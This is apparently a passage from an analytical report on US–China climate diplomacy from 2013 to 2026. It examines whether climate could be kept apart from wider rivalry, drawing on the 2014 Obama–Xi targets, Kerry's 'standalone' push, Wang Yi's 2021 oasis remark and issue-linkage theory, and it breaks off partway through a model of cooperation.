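# US–China climate cooperation as a test of keeping a shared global risk apart from rivalry

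## What it means to keep one issue apart from a rivalry

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gases than any other two countries and are each other's chief rivals. Since 2013 their governments have repeatedly tried to work together on climate change while quarrelling over Taiwan, trade, technology and human rights. They made joint announcements, and their cooperation was suspended and later resumed before ending after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The Diplomat's *Protecting the Global Climate Agenda in an Era of China-US Competition* (2025) called this a collapse.

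The record bears on whether two rivals can manage a danger that threatens both without first settling, or at least easing, all their other disputes. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

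Compartmentalization means continuing to cooperate on one issue despite disputes on others. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, asked China to do this within a week of Biden's inauguration in January 2021. According to the Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, he wanted both governments to treat climate as a "standalone" issue, whatever they thought of each other's conduct in the South China Sea or on human rights.

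The opposite of keeping an issue apart is issue linkage, in which a government makes its conduct on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another, as a reward, a penalty or a bargaining chip. A commentator in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat described China as doing this when it sought softer US policies on Taiwan and Hong Kong in return for progress on climate.

Détente is a general easing of tension between rivals, as opposed to agreement on a single issue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) applied the word to US–China relations in November 2026, when goodwill between the two presidents coexisted with new US curbs on AI chips, part of the export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Compartmentalization is meant for times when there is no détente, so climate cooperation that depends on a general thaw has not been kept apart from the rivalry.

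In this report, a channel is a standing arrangement for two governments to talk about one issue, such as a pair of envoys or a working group. A suspension is an announced halt to a channel, with the option of reopening it later.

### Three things "separate" can mean

An issue can be separate because it has its own negotiators. Todd Stern, President Obama's climate envoy, dealt for years with the same Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. In 2009 Xie told him that China could not agree to halve emissions by 2050, and Stern replied that he would not push. Stern recalled in a talk at the University of Chicago that Xie cited that conversation for years as a sign of their unusual relationship. Kerry's remit in 2021 also covered only climate change, and he and Xie held more than 20 virtual meetings in the first year. By contrast, the two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of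 their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Specialists can also keep talking when officials do not. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Kevin Rudd, then head of the Asia Society's policy institute, convened such meetings throughout 2020 with Xie and John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff. The participants concluded that the two countries should revive their official climate working group. Such people are useful, but they do not decide whether the talks continue. An envoy answers to a president, who must consider the whole relationship.

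A stricter kind of separation requires that neither government use climate progress to bargain over other issues. Kerry told reporters in September 2021 that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon". Stanway (2021), in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, wrote that Washington had long hoped to keep climate apart from its disputes with China, but Beijing believed that the two belonged together.

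Brookings' *Avoiding the climate canard in US-China relations* reports that officials leaving the first Trump administration warned that China was setting a trap for Biden, and that some thinkers in Asian capitals feared he would make concessions elsewhere to get climate cooperation. This sense of "separate" is also the hardest to check, because governments seldom publish the trades they considered and turned down. The evidence is mostly public demands and identifiable concessions.

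Keeping an issue apart can also mean that its channel survives a crisis, staying open when the two governments confront each other over something unrelated. This is much easier to observe, because a suspension has a date and usually a stated reason. It is also distinct from bargaining, since governments may bargain over a channel for years without closing it, or close it in protest without setting terms for reopening it.

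Whether climate was kept separate from the rivalry depends on which sense of "separate" is meant. Climate had dedicated negotiators for most of the time that both governments wanted to discuss it. Whether the talks were free of bargaining is disputed. They did not survive the crisis of August 2022, when China suspended them over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

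### Why climate looked like the best candidate

A 2021 commentary in The Japan Times argued that if the two countries could not work together on climate, they could not work together anywhere. The argument starts from the harm climate change threatens to do to both. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that drought, desertification, flooding and sea-level rise threaten China, with Shanghai particularly exposed, and that the Communist Party recognises such disasters would endanger its legitimacy. The United States has low-lying coastal cities and a fire-prone west, and neither country can protect itself from these dangers by defeating the other.

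Neither country can solve the problem alone. China produced 29.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 and the United States 11.1%, according to EDGAR, the European Union's emissions database, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Eliminating all US emissions that year would have left about 89% of the global total, and eliminating all of China's instead would have left about 70%.

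Together, the two countries accounted for just under 41% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. In November 2014, the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* put their joint share at "over one third". These two numbers are not evidence of a sharp rise, since the earlier one is only a round lower bound. Figures for carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, are better for comparison. The two countries emitted about 45% of it in 2014, by the figures in PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Global growth in CO2 emissions almost stalled in 2014*. Their share was about 44% in 2015 and 45% in 2024, by the more recent series in EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025).

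China emitted about 2.1 times as much carbon dioxide as the United States in 2015 and about 2.8 times as much in 2024. The two countries together are as indispensable as they were a decade ago, but more of the outcome now depends on China.

Climate may never have been such an easy case. Two countries that share a harm may still not be willing to pay to reduce it, because each gains when the other cuts emissions, and the costs of cutting come early while the benefits go to everyone. The damage also builds up slowly, so a government that leaves climate talks for three months sees no disaster follow, which makes the talks easy to suspend. And the rivalry has reached the energy transition itself, through trade barriers and contested supply chains. The failures of climate cooperation are therefore a worse sign for other shared risks if climate was the most promising candidate than if it was only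 a middling one.

### The treaties and the dates

Most of this diplomacy took place under two treaties. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992, and almost every country has joined it. It sets the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate and establishes the yearly conferences where governments negotiate.

Countries adopted the Paris Agreement under the convention in December 2015. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Under Biden, for example, the United States promised to cut its emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030. China's NDCs have included a date for its emissions peak, the year after which emissions fall and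 do not return to their earlier high.

The agreement requires countries to file climate targets (NDCs) and report on them, but it doesn't require them to meet the targets or penalize them for missing them. The United States and China can therefore each meet or abandon an NDC without talking to each other. The UN Environment Programme judged in 2025 that the latest round of targets would hardly change expected warming, according to Carbon Brief's *New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’ on expected warming*.

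A country can leave either treaty by giving a year's written notice. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under Trump. It rejoined on 19 February 2021, as Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program recounts, and its second exit took effect on 27 January 2026. It then gave notice that it would also leave the convention, a step no other country has announced. The United States remains a party to the convention until that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026).

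| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | US–China Climate Change Working Group first meets |
| November 2014 | Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announce national climate targets |
| September 2016 | Both countries formally join the Paris Agreement |
| June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave the agreement |
| February 2021 | United States rejoins the agreement |
| April 2021 | Kerry and Xie issue a joint statement on the climate crisis |
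| September 2021 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi tells Kerry that climate cooperation depends on wider relations |
| November 2021 | Joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow |
| August 2022 | China suspends climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| November 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali; climate talks resume |
| July 2023 | Kerry visits Beijing |
| November 2023 | Sunnylands statement on climate cooperation |
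| January 2025 | United States gives notice that it will leave the Paris Agreement |
| January 2026 | US exit from the agreement takes effect |
| February 2026 | United States gives notice that it will leave the UN climate convention |
| September 2026 | Agreement on the SI Dialogue and an AI incident channel |

### Three readings of the record

Kerry's hopeful view is that two rivals can keep cooperating against a danger they share, whatever else divides them. The strongest evidence against it would be a channel for cooperation closing over an unrelated dispute while both governments still say they care about the danger. A pause of a few weeks, after which the same people resume the same work without either side making concessions, would be weaker evidence than a long closure that ends only with concessions on other issues.

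Others argue that no issue can be kept apart from the rivalry, and that climate cooperation can last only as long as the wider relationship allows. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Kerry that cooperation in specific areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*. Tang and Wang (2023), in *Casting aside separation*, an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, also expected climate cooperation to lose momentum if relations kept worsening. Outside China, the energy analyst Lauri Myllyvirta called a stand-alone climate track a "pipe dream" in the South China Morning Post's *Climate crisis unlikely to turn rivals China and the US into green collaborators*.

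A channel that stayed open through a severe crisis would count against this view. So would a substantial climate agreement reached in a bad period without an earlier thaw. Relations between two large countries always include some friendly gesture that could be called a thaw, so a thaw should count only if it is visible in other areas and comes before the agreement. A thaw without climate cooperation would be weaker evidence, since it would refute only the claim that good relations are enough to produce cooperation, and Zhao's remark did not go that far.

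The remaining view is that talks matter less than industrial competition and domestic politics in each country. Alex Wang, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave one argument for it in 2021. Chinese leaders have long maintained that they act on climate because it benefits China and the world, not because of outside pressure. If that is so, Wang told Stanway, tension with the United States should not slow them down. Someone who accepts this view could also agree with Zhao that the talks will never be separate from the rivalry, but think this matters less.

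Two kinds of evidence would count against this last view. The first is a channel that kept working after the White House changed parties. The second is a change in emissions or policy that followed a joint agreement and that domestic plans, falling technology prices and ordinary economic fluctuations do not explain. The second is hard to find because nobody can observe how the decade after 2014 would have gone without the talks.

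## The case that climate can be kept separate, and the 2014 announcement behind it

The case for keeping climate apart from the US–China rivalry comes mainly from Todd Stern and John Kerry, two Americans who negotiated with Beijing, though they hoped for slightly different things.

Stern first met Xie Zhenhua in Washington in March 2009, less than two months after Obama took office. Their countries had opposed each other in UN climate talks for years. They also disagreed over the South China Sea, human rights, the Dalai Lama, China's currency and the pressure on American companies to hand over intellectual property. Stern recalled in a podcast interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), that he told Xie climate could still become a "positive pillar" in the relationship. He thought working together would help both the climate and relations generally. Xie neither agreed nor disagreed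 at first, according to Stern's account in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*.

Kerry argued for keeping climate separate on 27 January 2021, when a reporter asked how he would get China to negotiate after some difficult years. He listed intellectual property theft, market access and the South China Sea, and said those issues "will never be traded for anything that has to do with ...", according to the transcript in CNN's *White House Holds Briefing Before Biden Signs Climate Executive Actions* (2021). He called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize", citing the two countries' share of the world's emissions.

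Time reported that Kerry was also trying to calm the fear that Biden would make concessions. He was therefore promising that the United States would not make concessions on other issues in exchange for climate progress, but he could not promise that China would not ask for them. Beijing rejected the standalone idea the next day, as The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021) reported, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the objection to Kerry that September.

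Stern saw climate cooperation as a pillar of the US–China relationship, and wanted it partly because it would help the rest of the relationship. Although this link was meant to be friendly, it gives a government a reason to stop the climate talks when it wants to show how bad relations have become, because continuing them would suggest that things are still all right. Kerry's approach, which treats climate as a standalone issue, avoids this problem, but only if both governments accept it.

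Stern also had an argument that did not depend on improving relations. He said in 2019 that the United States had "no choice" but to work with China because China emitted so much. That is a good reason to want cooperation, but a weaker one to expect other disputes to stay out of it, since the more one government needs an agreement, the more the other can ask in return.

In remarks recorded in Grabien's *John Kerry on Climate*, Kerry again called climate "not for trade" and, as a precedent, pointed to how effectively the two countries had worked together from 2013 to 2015.

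### The working group and the refrigerant deal

Little in Obama's first term suggested that this would happen. The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 ended badly, and China felt unfairly blamed. A Chinese negotiator called the United States a "preening pig" at a later meeting, according to a Harvard Law School profile of Stern. Stern set out to build a better relationship with Xie. He estimated in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)* that they met more than a hundred times, and each took the other to his home town. "Countries act based on interests, not because their guy likes our guy," he told Harvard Law School, but he thought trust made it easier to find common ground.

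Kerry became secretary of state in early 2013. Stern recalled on the podcast Cleaning Up that the two governments set up their Climate Change Working Group around Kerry's visit to China that April. The group ran joint projects on vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency, emissions data, forests and industrial boilers. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of senior officials from both countries, gave it a deadline each summer for agreeing on something new. This work was not politically difficult, but it gave the two governments a standing channel on climate.

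The first sizeable agreement concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted them to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and people realised only later that HFCs strongly warm the climate. Stern and Xie began negotiating in Beijing and continued by telephone for a couple of weeks. In June 2013, at their first meeting as presidents, held at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi announced that their governments would work to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A second short agreement followed that September.

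Stern called the HFC deal the biggest result of the Sunnylands meeting. The deal led to the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase HFCs down. Kerry told reporters in 2021 that fully enforcing the amendment could avoid half a degree of warming.

### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they should do next. Obama was due in Beijing that November for a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. A member of Stern's team suggested that the two presidents jointly announce at the summit the targets that each country would take to the Paris conference a year later. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to appear alongside the United States, because it had to consider its ties with other developing countries.

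In *How a deal was sealed*, the journalist Goodell reconstructed what happened next, largely from interviews with Stern and John Podesta, then Obama's main climate adviser. In February Stern telephoned Xie from Seoul to sound him out. Kerry raised the plan in Beijing a few days later with Xi and other leaders, who found it interesting but, in Podesta's words, "were not eager to pursue it". The only public sign of these talks was a joint statement of 15 February, in which the two governments agreed to share information about their post-2020 climate plans (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014).

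The Americans concluded that the presidents would have to take up climate change themselves. In March Obama sent Xi a private letter that covered North Korea's nuclear weapons and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea, among other subjects, and proposed a climate agreement. Podesta's summary of the proposal was that an agreement would be worthwhile if both countries made serious contributions after 2020.

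Obama needed an emissions target to offer China, but Congress would not pass a climate law, so the target had to rest on powers he already held. In June his Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule to cut carbon emissions from power plants by 30% by 2030, which his negotiators could use to show the Chinese that they were serious.

In July Kerry, Podesta and Stern went to Beijing for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The climate negotiators spent a full day with their Chinese counterparts, working through what different levels of emissions cuts would cost. Xie and Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier responsible for climate, told Podesta and Stern that a deal might be possible, but not before 2015. On the last day Stern told Goodell that he did not even know whether China's target would be a limit on carbon, a limit on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

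Obama wrote again in the first week of September about what his November visit could produce, above all the climate announcement. Xi then stayed away from a UN climate summit in New York, which some outsiders read as a bad sign. He sent Zhang, who made the unusual request to meet Obama. Zhang told him that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to announce the deal in Beijing around the time of the APEC summit.

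The talks had produced no numbers until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing and China offered to stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Chinese replied that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest leadership body, had already approved 2030.

Podesta and Stern expected critics at home to complain that China had won permission to pollute more for another 16 years, so they pressed China to publish its internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. The Chinese hesitated. They also wanted wording about the different duties of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept, and Podesta and Stern went home without a deal.

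Emails and calls continued for days. Even the plan to announce the targets jointly remained uncertain until shortly before Obama took off, according to a Politico report quoted in Friends of the Earth's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014). The negotiators settled the text the day before the summit began. China agreed to publish its 20% goal, to try to reach its emissions peak early and to describe the targets as part of a longer move to a low-carbon economy. The United States accepted language that kept the distinction between developed and developing countries. Obama and Xi announced the targets on 12 November, which surprised most people because nobody had leaked the talks.

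### What "intends" and "best efforts" commit to

The wording of the targets, as China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) printed it, was as follows.

| Country | What it "intends" | What it will make "best efforts" to do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "reducing its emissions by 26%-28% below its 2005 level in 2025" | "reduce its emissions by 28%" |
| China | "the peaking of CO2 emissions around 2030" | "peak early" |
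| China | "increase the share of non-fossil fuels" in primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuel) "to around 20% by 2030" | None stated |

The American target sets an amount and a year for cutting greenhouse gas emissions in general. China's target covers only carbon dioxide, and it gives an approximate year for emissions to peak but no figure for how high the peak would be.

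Neither promise was binding. The day after the announcement, Harvard law professor Goldsmith (2014) pointed out in *The U.S.-China Climate “Deal” Does Less Than Has Been Hyped* that a country that intends to do something and tries its best has broken no promise if it fails. He found no obligations in the text, "not even soft ones", apart from an empty commitment to reach an agreement in Paris, and noted that neither country had made its target depend on the other's.

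Bodansky (2014), in *A Big Deal on Climate?*, accepted most of this but disagreed about how much it mattered. He replied that a legally binding target offers no guarantee either, and that a public one still puts pressure on a government to meet it. He was more worried that the American target reflected one administration's policies, which an election could overturn. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, had already called the plan "unrealistic", as the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported.

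Bodansky thought the announcement was a "moderately big deal", partly because it had been so hard to reach. He argued that the negotiators would not have needed months if the targets had only described what both countries were going to do anyway. This is less convincing in light of Goodell's account, since governments can find it very hard to agree on what to say in public about plans they made at home. In the last two weeks, the two sides argued largely about whether China would publish a goal it already had and how the text would describe developing countries. China's leaders had settled on 2030 before the Americans saw the date, and the Americans failed to change it. Stern said the American side had built its target on legal powers it knew it had, as quoted in Climate Home News' *Todd Stern on China, India and the UN climate deal*.

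The plans were still ambitious. The White House calculated that the United States would have to cut emissions by 2.3–2.8% a year after 2020, about twice the earlier pace. To meet its energy goal, China would need another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the entire generating capacity of the United States at the time. The forecasts Bodansky collected are less clear on whether China's target for peak emissions was ambitious. Researchers at Tsinghua University and MIT expected China's emissions to peak only around 2040 under existing policies, while Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had two scenarios, with peaks in 2025 and 2035. The US government's own forecast put the country's energy-related emissions in 2025 at only about 10% below their 2005 level, far short of the target.

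Neither country's target in the 2014 announcement depended on the other's, so a quarrel over Taiwan or trade did not release either country from its target. But nothing in the text protected the climate talks themselves from such a quarrel.

### Hacking, Hong Kong and the South China Sea

The negotiators were working amid tense relations between the two countries. Orville Schell, a China specialist at the Asia Society, told Goodell that relations had been "on a downhill slide" and described Obama and Xi as wary of each other. On the day of the announcement, Xi said at their joint news conference that he had told Obama the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong were illegal, and that foreign countries should not interfere, according to the official US record (govinfo, 2014). The two leaders disagreed publicly about Hong Kong and stood by a climate agreement within the same hour.

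A better test had come in the spring. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese army officers for hacking into American companies. It was the most direct confrontation up to then over hacking backed by the Chinese government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014), and the first time the department had charged hackers working for any state. China immediately suspended the activities of the China–US Cyber Working Group and accused Washington of a "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014).

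The two governments' cyber group had been meeting for about a year, according to The Washington Times (2014), so it was roughly as old as their climate group. The cyber group closed in May. About seven weeks later, the climate negotiators spent their day in Beijing reviewing the costs of emissions cuts. Nobody has reported any Chinese threat to stop the climate talks over the indictments.

This is the best single piece of evidence that climate was separate in those years, but it is not conclusive. China suspended the talks that dealt with the subject of the quarrel. A government determined to keep climate apart would do this, but so would one that retaliates in kind and saves wider measures for worse offences. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when the offence is grave enough, and China may not have considered the one in May 2014 that grave. The comparison does show that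 a dedicated working group does not protect cooperation when the dispute is about the group's own subject.

When official talks stop, Track II dialogue can suffer too. Cao (2014) reports in *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks* that a Chinese security expert at a non-governmental computer centre said it was now a bad time for cybersecurity institutes to hold conferences.

Meanwhile, climate cooperation grew. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the presidents issued a second joint statement, with new domestic policies and a shared position on the Paris Agreement. In it they described their 2014 announcement as marking "a new pillar in their bilateral relationship" (USC US-China Institute, *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, 2015). Stern had used almost the same words to Xie six years earlier. Stern recalled that Xi told Obama in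 Paris that November that climate had become a "bright spot".

A third statement followed in March 2016, and both countries formally joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), issued that day, presented all this as continuous cooperation that began at Sunnylands.

Less than eight weeks earlier, on 12 July, an international tribunal had ruled against China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea. China rejected the ruling, and the United States urged it to comply. Neither government let this delay the climate ceremony. It was not a severe test, though, because the Philippines, not the United States, had brought the case, and Obama and Xi had already said publicly in March that they would join the agreement that year.

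### How far the wider relationship helped

Some of the record suggests that climate was not kept entirely separate. Obama first put the proposal to Xi in writing in a letter that also dealt with North Korea and the South China Sea. This shows that the climate negotiators could not get far without leaders who had the whole relationship to manage. Presidents often cover many subjects in one letter, so it does not show that Obama offered anything on the other subjects in return for a climate deal, and no account of the talks suggests that he did.

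The 2014 summit also produced agreements outside climate. James Green, the former US official who interviewed Stern for Georgetown University, counted four areas of agreement. Busby (2014) mentioned announcements on trade and regional security, and Klein mentioned a deal on high-tech goods that still needed World Trade Organization approval. The two militaries agreed to notify each other of major activities and to follow common rules when their ships and aircraft met.

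These agreements came at the same summit as the climate deal, so they are not evidence of an earlier thaw that made it possible. But they make it hard to know what would have happened to the climate deal if the rest of the visit had gone badly. The summit also helped the deal by giving the American negotiators some leverage in the last days. Goodell reported that China, as the host, wanted something big to announce, while Podesta thought the Americans could still walk away if the text was not good enough. That leverage depended on both leaders wanting a successful meeting, and in a worse year there might have been no meeting.

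Stern has said that the relationship in the Obama years was never easy but was "much less strained" than it had become by 2024. This fits with Schell's judgement, because relations could be getting worse in 2014 and still be far better than they were a decade later.

### Which kind of separation the record supports

The years from 2013 to 2016 support the claim that climate had its own negotiators and agenda. Stern and Xie led the talks throughout, backed by a working group, and kept climate separate from the two governments' other disputes. The talks stalled twice in 2014, after Kerry's visit in February and again in July. Obama's letters and Xi's decision got them moving again.

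The record also fits the claim that neither government used climate to bargain over something else. Every concession that Goodell describes was about climate: China published an energy goal, and the United States accepted a phrase about developing countries. But most of what is known about the talks comes from Stern and Podesta, so a side deal could have stayed hidden. The agreement also required so little beyond what each side might have planned anyway that neither had much reason to demand other concessions. If an American president had asked China to bring its emissions peak forward by five years, China might have asked for more in return.

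These years offer little evidence of whether the climate channel could survive a real crisis, because the two countries had none comparable to August 2022. The channel survived serious disputes over the indictments and the tribunal's ruling, but China had milder ways to respond to each. When Kerry cited this record in 2021, he was asking for the same separation under much worse conditions. Biden's administration had just endorsed its predecessor's finding that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, and his defence secretary had called China "the most significant threat" to the United States.

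## The case that no issue stands apart, and Wang Yi's 2021 remark

China turned down Kerry's request for a standalone climate track twice in 2021. Spokesman Zhao Lijian refused it in January with his remark about greenhouse flowers, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi refused it in September, comparing climate cooperation to an oasis surrounded by desert. Chinese commentators kept using the oasis image, and Liu (2023) used it in *Climate oasis requires actions by US* to argue that Washington had to act.

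### The call of 1 September 2021

Kerry was in Tianjin to talk with Xie Zhenhua before that November's UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 2 September 2021* (2021), people expected him to press China to stop financing coal plants abroad. Wang Yi spoke to him by video link. According to CGTN's *Improved China-U.S. ties needed for climate change cooperation* (2021), China's pandemic rules required every official who met Kerry in person to quarantine for two weeks, and Wang offered this as proof of China's sincerity.

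Wang spoke mostly about US–China relations rather than climate. According to the official English account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), he blamed the bad state of relations on "a major strategic miscalculation" by the United States, which he said should stop treating China as a threat and a rival. "The ball now is in the U.S. court," he told Kerry. He said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Climate cooperation, he said, "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

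The two governments gave different accounts of Kerry's reply. In the Chinese account, he said that cooperation on climate could create opportunities to deal with the difficulties in the relationship. That is close to Stern's old argument that climate could be a pillar of relations, and it concedes that climate and the wider relationship are connected. In the State Department's summary, as Stanway quoted it, Kerry urged China to cut emissions further and said nothing about the wider relationship. Each government published the part of the reply that suited its position on whether climate was separate from the rest of the relationship.

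### "Sooner or later" or "very soon"

Many English-speaking readers saw a sharper version of the remark from Reuters, which quoted Wang as saying that "the oasis could be desertified very soon". The ministry's English text has "sooner or later", as do Carbon Brief, which worked from the official Chinese transcript, and the state-run Global Times' *Climate cooperation part of China-US ties; US should meet China halfway* (2021).

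A Chinese state newspaper, as well as foreign media, used "very soon". The phrase appears in China Daily's editorial *Right soil needed for fruitful climate talks* (2021), though the sentence is so close to the Reuters one that the paper may have copied it. An early Reuters story in BusinessWorld attributed the quotation to a ministry statement published late that Wednesday, so a first version may have been worded differently. On balance, "sooner or later" is the better rendering, because the ministry chose to keep it on record and an independent reader found the same meaning in the Chinese.

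The two versions also differ on whether the desert is hypothetical. The ministry's text introduces it with an "if", while in the Reuters version Wang says that "surrounding the oasis is a desert", as though relations were already beyond repair.

If Wang said "very soon", his remark was close to a threat. The Glasgow climate summit was two months away, and an American envoy would conclude that the talks might end before then unless Washington conceded something. If he said "sooner or later", he was describing a slow decline, in which climate cooperation could continue for years in a bad relationship, with fewer meetings and weaker agreements, without anyone deciding to end it.

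Other Chinese officials spoke that week as if they meant the slower kind. On the day of the call, a ministry spokesman said the two countries could cooperate on climate despite their differences (CGTN, *China calls for cooperation in fight against climate change*, 2021). The next day, Vice-Premier Han Zheng told Kerry he hoped both sides would focus on carrying out their April joint statement (Xinhua, *Vice-premier meets US climate envoy via video link*, 2021). Yang Jiechi, China's most senior diplomat, said Beijing was open to climate cooperation and in the same meeting told the United States to "correct wrongdoings" (DW, *China and US agree to cooperate on climate change*, 2021).

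As a claim about the world, the milder wording is almost impossible to refute. An agreement reached the following month does not contradict "sooner or later", and any breakdown in the following decade appears to confirm it. The suspension of August 2022 does not fit the wording especially well either. The Chinese government decided on it eleven months after the call, in response to one event, whereas an oasis dries up gradually.

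### Why China should help with Washington's priority

The Chinese argument is stronger than the metaphor. Biden had made climate a priority, and his envoy was the one asking for meetings. In the same months, his administration kept tariffs on Chinese goods, sanctioned Chinese officials and firms, and gathered allies against Beijing. China Daily's editorial objected that the United States could not expect help in "specific areas handpicked by the US" while trying to contain China everywhere else. Zhao had said much the same in January. The China Project quoted him as saying that no one should imagine they could ask for China's support in global affairs "when they blatantly interfere in China's domestic affairs".

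Compartmentalization requires someone to choose which issues to protect, so it isn't neutral. Kerry's proposal protected climate, where Washington wanted something from Beijing, but not the issues where Beijing wanted something from Washington. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would get climate cooperation while keeping its sanctions. Beijing still held its position in July 2023, when a Xinhua commentary rejected dividing the relationship into separate areas for cooperation, competition and suppression. The commentary called this unrealistic in practice and unacceptable to Beijing, according to DW's *克里告诉中国将气候与政治分开 北京会接受吗?* (2023).

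Solar panels were the best example for this argument. The United States had imposed sanctions on solar manufacturers with ties to Xinjiang, the region where it accused China of abusing the Uyghurs. Washington was asking China to move faster to clean energy while penalising Chinese companies that made the equipment for it. Reuters' *China-US climate cooperation inseparable from wider trade issues* (2021) reported that, after his talks in Tianjin, Kerry acknowledged that wider disputes could harm climate cooperation and brought up the solar sanctions himself.

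The American answer is that abuses in Xinjiang are wrong whatever the factories produce, and that a government that overlooked them to get cheap panels would be making the trade Kerry had promised not to make. This is a good defence of the sanctions, but it does not help keep climate separate. The same measure is a human rights policy, a trade barrier and an obstacle to cutting emissions, and neither government can treat it as only one of these.

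A week after the call, China's vice-commerce minister, Wang Shouwen, told a US–China trade event in Xiamen that cooperation on cutting carbon could not be separated from the wider trade issues between the two countries. He was friendlier than the foreign minister, also saying that low-carbon cooperation would help both sides meet their targets and would boost trade in general. Edmund Downie, a fellow at Columbia University's energy policy centre, similarly told Carbon Brief that "so many" of the important climate issues were hard to isolate from the two countries' other disputes, and that the tensions "put a ceiling on the results" of their talks.

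China's formal demands went far beyond trade. When Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, visited Tianjin in July 2021, Chinese officials presented "two lists" and "three bottom lines". Caixin's *China-U.S. Tensions Jeopardize Cooperation on Climate Change, Foreign Minister Says* (2021) described these as a basket of demands. They included caution over Taiwan, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea, and an end to interference in China's internal affairs. Wang Yi later told Kerry that Washington should respond to them.

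The Chinese case is weakest here. A dispute over solar sanctions obviously bears on climate, but one over Tibet does not, and no American president could have met all of China's demands. Beijing also did not say publicly what it would do about emissions in return, as a government seeking a trade usually would. The demands look more like a description of the relationship China wanted than an offer, though China may have made a private offer that went unreported.

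Treating climate action as a favour to the United States is also odd. China Daily's editorial itself called climate change "an acute existential threat to humanity" and said that promoting cooperation should be a non-negotiable responsibility for both countries, before attaching conditions. Li Shuo, a climate adviser at Greenpeace, told Reuters that "it is soon all going to be desert" if the two countries did not make progress together fast enough.

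Beijing has a partial reply to this, which is that it can withhold cooperation and still cut emissions. Joint statements and envoy meetings mattered to Biden, who wanted to show that the United States was leading on climate again, and China could give them up without changing any of its power plants. The warning was believable because China would lose little by carrying it out. But it gave China only limited leverage, since Washington would lose only the talks while China continued the cuts it was making for its own purposes.

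### What linkage does to cooperation

Many economists and political scientists regard issue linkage as a way to make cooperation easier. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, argued that two countries can sometimes reach a deal on a pair of issues when neither issue alone would offer enough to both, because each gives way where the other has more to gain. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied governments that deal with each other repeatedly on several issues and are tempted to cheat on each one. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, showed how, when companies compete in more than one market, a strong incentive to cooperate in one can make up for a weak incentive in another.

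Suppose two governments cooperate on one issue, and each gains a benefit b every year. Either can cheat for a one-off gain g, but the other then stops cooperating for good, so the cheater loses b every year after that.

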